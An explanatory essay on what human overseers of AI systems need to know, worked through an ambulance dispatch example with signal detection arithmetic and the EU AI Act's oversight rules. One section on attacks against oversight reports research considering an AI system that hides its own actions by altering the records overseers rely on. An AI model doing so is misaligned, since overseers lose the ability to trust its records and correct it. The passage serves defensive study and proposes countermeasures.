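Narayanan and Feigh's experiment gives this reply some support. When the two agents processed the flood and no-go data in the same way, they showed participants identical maps, and in 6 of the 12 tasks both maps were wrong. Participants had no correct version to compare them with. When the agents processed the data differently, only one was wrong at a time, so a conflict between the maps was a sign that something needed checking.

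Even so, Narayanan and Feigh say such conflicts damage the agents' joint work. Participants handled these conflicts better when they knew why the agents differed, so a team can make better use of independent opinions if it shares an understanding of how each member tends to go wrong.

In practice, goals, facts and judgements are hard to separate. If the operator and the system rely on the same incorrect fact, they can make the same mistake even when they reach their conclusions separately. The Mars landing experiment showed that asking people to decide first doesn't fully protect them from the system's influence either.

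Forming a separate opinion also takes time, so the service has to choose which decisions need one. For a possible stroke, the operator could listen to the call and enter her view before the system's rating appears, because she can hear things that the notes leave out. She would add much less by choosing a vehicle separately, since she would usually be working from the same map as the system.

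## What must an overseer know for human oversight to work?

An ambulance operator who listens to a possible stroke call before the dispatch system's rating appears is checking the system as well as using it. If her employer has assigned her to monitor it and step in to reduce risk, she is also its overseer. The overseer can be someone else, such as a doctor who reviews last month's calls. These roles require different knowledge, and people who argue for human oversight usually don't specify what it involves.

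Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to choose and train people for the role and can't count on an operator happening to notice an error. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and the overseer's awareness is only a means to that end.

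The framework came out of a 2025 seminar for researchers in fields from law to psychology. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, using it showed that two overseers might each leave a decision to the other. The trials showed that people could use the framework, but not that using it reduces harm.

### Taking over, catching errors and beating either alone

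Gaube and colleagues list the aims of oversight in order of difficulty. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. To take over, the overseer needs a current picture of the city, which takes time to rebuild if she has lost it.

The second is error detection. The overseer has to recognise a wrong output while the system appears to be working normally, then decide whether to override it. To do this, she needs evidence from outside the system, such as the caller's voice.

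The third, which the researchers call synergy, is for the person and the system together to do better than either alone. The overseer then has to know when not to intervene, so she needs a fair idea of whether her judgement is better than the system's for each kind of decision. In the experiments that Vaccaro's group collected, people and AI systems fell short of synergy on average.

The order doesn't always hold. An overseer can see from one record that the system has chosen a vehicle with a faulty defibrillator, but to take over 40 open calls she needs to know the state of the whole city. An ambulance service should therefore test its overseers on what it relies on them to do, and not assume that someone who catches errors can also take over.

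### Different knowledge at each layer

Oversight also happens at different speeds. Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight, which they illustrate with an AI tool for medical scans. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. In systemic oversight, a designer notices that the tool's performance is drifting over many scans and retrains it. In compliance oversight, a compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining to meet the hospital's legal or contractual obligations.

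The table applies Endsley's three levels of awareness to each layer in the ambulance service.

| | Real-time: overseer in the control room | Systemic: analyst reviewing a month of calls | Compliance: officer responsible for legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The proposed vehicle, the age of its position, any warnings | Error rates by type of call and district, how often overseers object, the date of the last update | Complaints, incident reports, gaps in the records, who has had training |
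| Understand | Whether this assignment is wrong for this patient | Whether a rise in missed strokes comes from the system, the callers or the overseers | Which duty the service has failed to meet, and who is responsible |
| Project | What will happen if she accepts, overrides or stops the system | Whether the problem will grow, and which new errors retraining might cause | Whether the service will still meet its duties after an update or with fewer staff |

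Some problems are nearly impossible for an overseer to notice in real time. Suppose the system misses 30% of strokes when the caller has a strong accent and 20% otherwise. An overseer who deals with three strokes reported by callers with strong accents in a shift has a 34% chance of encountering no misses. The chance would be 51% if the system missed 20% of strokes for all callers, so she can learn very little from one shift. She may not even find out about a miss, because the hospital makes the diagnosis later. An analyst with the hospitals' diagnoses for 300 such strokes would expect about 90 misses, compared with 60 at the 20% rate, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain.

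The analyst's finding helps the next caller only if it reaches the overseer in the control room, who can then listen more carefully to callers with strong accents until the developer fixes the system. Conversely, Gaube and colleagues suggest that an overseer who detects a risk she can't deal with herself should flag it to the systemic layer. Everyone therefore needs to know what the others can see and change, which is part of team situation awareness.

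### What EU law requires overseers to understand

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists these systems, including those that classify emergency calls or dispatch ambulances. The Act's recitals explain that such systems make decisions in situations critical to people's lives and health.

The requirement is in Article 14. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, the supplier has to provide a system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

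- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies, faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely

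The first item describes a mental model and the monitoring that depends on it. Interpreting output is level 2 awareness. No item mentions predicting what the system will do next, although an overseer needs expectations to recognise "unexpected" performance.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a test of what an overseer knows during a shift. An overseer with a good display and training could still be out of the loop during a night shift. However, Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence such as freeze-probe results.

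For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this would be disproportionate under the law in areas such as policing or border control. The second person adds little if she relies on the first person's verdict.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates, partly because the technical standards were late:

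| AI system | When the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as ambulance dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

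A public ambulance service in the EU that bought its dispatch system in 2026 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly after December 2027. The amendment also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, but now have to take measures to help them develop that literacy.

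### Knowing enough, and being able to act on it

An overseer who knows everything she needs to know can still fail. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argued that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions, only one of which is about knowledge. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) both use these conditions.

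| Condition | What it requires | Closest requirement in the AI Act | How the ambulance overseer could fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Knowing enough about the system and about the consequences of intervening | Understand, monitor and interpret | She doesn't know that stopping the system also stops its warnings about closed roads |
| Causal power | Being able to change what the system does | Override and stop | The vehicle leaves before she can object |
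| Self-control | Being in charge of her own actions | None directly, though employers must give support | She is exhausted at the end of a long shift |
| Fitting intentions | Being motivated to do the job properly | None directly | Her manager rewards quick approvals, so she stops checking |

The first condition also covers the consequences of the overseer's own actions. Article 14 requires that the system can halt in a safe state, but a dispatch system that stops safely still leaves 40 calls without vehicles. Before she stops the system, the overseer needs to know who will assign vehicles to those calls.

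"If and only if" makes effectiveness sound all-or-nothing, but each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. An overseer can be a little tired and still be capable, for example. To decide whether she is effective enough, the service has to measure how many errors she catches.

### Error detection as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. In signal detection theory, a person looks for evidence of a signal, here a wrong assignment, among cases that can look similar, and objects once the evidence passes some threshold. Her results depend on both how well she can tell wrong assignments from right ones and how high that threshold is.

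Suppose that 20 of 1,000 assignments are wrong, and compare a wary overseer with one who has grown used to a reliable system.

| | Wary overseer | Overseer used to a reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assignments she flags | 70%, or 14 of 20 | 40%, or 8 of 20 |
| Right assignments she flags | 10%, or 98 of 980 | 2%, or about 20 of 980 |
| Share of her objections that are correct | 13% | 29% |

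The second overseer finds barely half as many errors, but she is just as good at telling right from wrong. The usual measure of this ability is:

d′ = *z*(share of wrong assignments flagged) − *z*(share of right assignments flagged)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 10% becomes −1.28. The wary overseer's d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or 1.80. The other's is −0.25 + 2.05, also 1.80, so the two differ only in how readily they object. The formula assumes that the evidence for right and wrong assignments follows bell curves of the same width.

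Which overseer is better depends on the harm each kind of mistake causes. The wary one catches 6 more errors and raises about 78 more false alarms, or 13 for each extra error caught. If a false alarm delays an ambulance by a minute, her approach is worthwhile only if a missed error does more harm than 13 such delays. It probably does for a cardiac arrest but not for a sprained ankle, so the service could ask overseers to be more wary about some calls than others.

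Objecting less often can also be a sensible response to a better system. If an update halves the number of wrong assignments to 10 in 1,000, the wary overseer will find 7 of them and raise 99 false alarms. One in 15 of her objections will be correct, compared with one in eight before the update. She has good reason to object less often, but if she does, she will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

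An overseer with better information can catch more errors without raising more false alarms. If hearing callers' voices raised the second overseer's d′ from 1.8 to 2.5, she could catch 13 errors instead of 8 while keeping her false alarms at about 20. Gaube and colleagues list preconditions for monitoring that help identify what an overseer lacks. The evidence has to be available in time, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. In Tempe, the evidence that the software was in trouble never reached the operator.

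By contrast, a warning about automation bias probably changes mainly the overseer's threshold for objecting. A service that gives this warning, as Article 14 might encourage, may get more objections but not better ones. The number of objections is therefore a poor measure of oversight. Someone who flagged 112 assignments at random would object as often as the wary overseer but would catch about 2 errors instead of 14. To tell the two apart, the service needs cases where it knows the right answer, such as planted errors, which can also reveal when a supervisor has begun approving requests out of habit.

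### When the system is too fast to follow

Real-time oversight assumes that a person has time to judge each decision. Gaube and colleagues accept that this may not be feasible when many AI agents interact, and that such systems may also need guardrails that developers set before deployment. People can then act on the system's limits and overall behaviour.

The overseer needs to know how fast harm can build up compared with how fast she can respond. Suppose the service's rota agents start sending crews wrong messages at 40 a minute. If an alarm sounds after 5 minutes and she needs another 10 to understand the problem and stop the agents, crews will have received 600 wrong messages. If the developer has capped the agents at 100 messages an hour, they will reach the cap after two and a half minutes, and crews will have received only 100. The cap limits the harm even if she is slow, but she has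 to know that it exists, that it is working and what it doesn't cover, such as shifts the agents change without sending a message.

Overall figures can also hide a serious local problem. If a tenth of all calls come from the north and the average response time there rises from 8 minutes to 14, the city's average rises by only 0.6 minutes, which an overseer could mistake for the effect of a busy week. An overseer who works from totals needs to know which groups to look at separately, but she can usually list only the problems that someone has already thought of.

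It is unclear how well this kind of supervision fits Article 14. The article allows safeguards built in by the supplier, and it requires oversight to suit the system's level of autonomy. But it also calls for overseers to be able to override the output "in any particular situation", which nobody can do in practice for thousands of decisions a minute. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" may leave room for limits and overall monitoring instead.

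### A job that people can keep doing

Overseers can lose their motivation and attention if the job is badly designed. Faas and colleagues asked 12 people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They worked in groups of three and had 20 minutes to check the grades on two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Afterwards they discussed what had helped or frustrated them and designed better screens on paper.

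Many people overseeing an AI system that graded tests tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew about the system's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had awarded wrongly, to make sure borderline cases were fair, or to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. They wanted to have a clear role, understand the system's abilities and decisions, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with other overseers and with the AI system itself.

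Faas and colleagues connected these needs to research on work design, which describes good jobs as stimulating, allowing people to develop mastery and autonomy, involving other people and making tolerable demands. For the ambulance overseer, this might mean receiving the hospital's diagnosis for the stroke calls she reviewed. She would get better at recognising strokes and see that her checks had helped someone. She would also learn which kinds of call the system gets wrong, which she needs to know anyway.

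Enjoyment and safety can conflict. Participants liked tests that were easy to grade, but the system may make its worst mistakes on other tests. The study was also small and brief, and it relied on participants' own accounts of their experience. It can suggest ways to make oversight more bearable, but it can't show whether doing so helps overseers catch more errors over a year.

Targets that reward quick approval will tend to make overseers require stronger grounds before they object, however well they understand the system. Gaube and colleagues also warn against such targets.

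### When someone corrupts what the overseer sees

An overseer's picture of an AI system can also be wrong because someone has tampered with the data behind it. Ditz and colleagues examined oversight as an IT system that attackers might target. They point out that oversight creates new points of attack, because overseers have special powers over AI systems and depend on data that other people could alter.

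An attack could undermine any of the four conditions. Someone could falsify the information that reaches the overseer, cut her connection so that she can't intervene, take over her account and act in her name, or bribe her. Ditz and colleagues also consider an AI system that hides its own actions by changing the records that overseers rely on. Their analysis is theoretical and concerns a generic system, so it doesn't show how often any of this happens.

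A freeze probe might not reveal such an attack. If the experimenter takes the right answers from the same corrupted records, an overseer who believes those records will get a perfect score. The ambulance service can reduce this risk by storing logs where the dispatch system can't change them, and by comparing what the screen shows with a separate source, such as crews' radio reports. Ditz and colleagues recommend monitoring the surrounding computers and networks for intrusions. Overseers need to know that their screen could be wrong, and whom to call if it doesn't match the radio reports.

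### Can a requirement for oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), objects that rules of this kind can legitimise systems that nobody can really supervise. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rule allows an organisation to use a risky system as long as a person oversees it.
2. People are often unable to do the overseeing that the rule assumes.
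3. The organisation can therefore use a faulty system while appearing to have made it safe.
4. When the system causes harm, the organisation and its supplier can blame the overseer.

Much research on vigilance and loss of awareness supports the second step. Gaube and colleagues also take the last step seriously, and warn that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers or organisations. Green prefers institutional oversight, in which a public body must justify using the system at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works.

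Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that Article 14 makes oversight one of several requirements, aimed particularly at risks that remain after the others are met, rather than a substitute for a sound system. It also requires effective oversight, which a person who merely clicks "approve" doesn't provide. But this reply depends on enforcement, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that regulators will find it hard to turn the requirement into testable criteria.

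Layers of oversight can partly make up for one another's weaknesses. If the overseer in the control room can't see that the system misjudges callers with strong accents, an analyst can find the error in a month of records. But the analyst can't help patients whose strokes the system has already missed, and she may never look if her employer believes that the control room catches everything.

The most practical reply is that imperfect oversight can still be better than none. The overseer who has grown used to a reliable system catches only 8 of 20 errors, but that leaves 12 wrong assignments in 1,000 instead of 20. Green argues that this may be the wrong comparison, because the service might not have approved the system without an overseer. Suppose that operators dispatching by hand get 15 assignments in 1,000 wrong, and that false alarms do no harm. The system with its overseer then makes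 fewer errors than manual dispatch only if she catches more than 5 of its 20 errors. Catching 8 would justify the service's approval, while catching only 4 would leave patients less safe than they were with manual dispatch.

The service can test whether she catches the system's errors by planting known ones before it relies on her, and again after each update. If she catches too few, the service can restrict the system to calls that it handles better alone than a person does, or return to manual dispatch. Gaube and colleagues list as an open question what regulators and designers should do when meaningful oversight isn't achievable.
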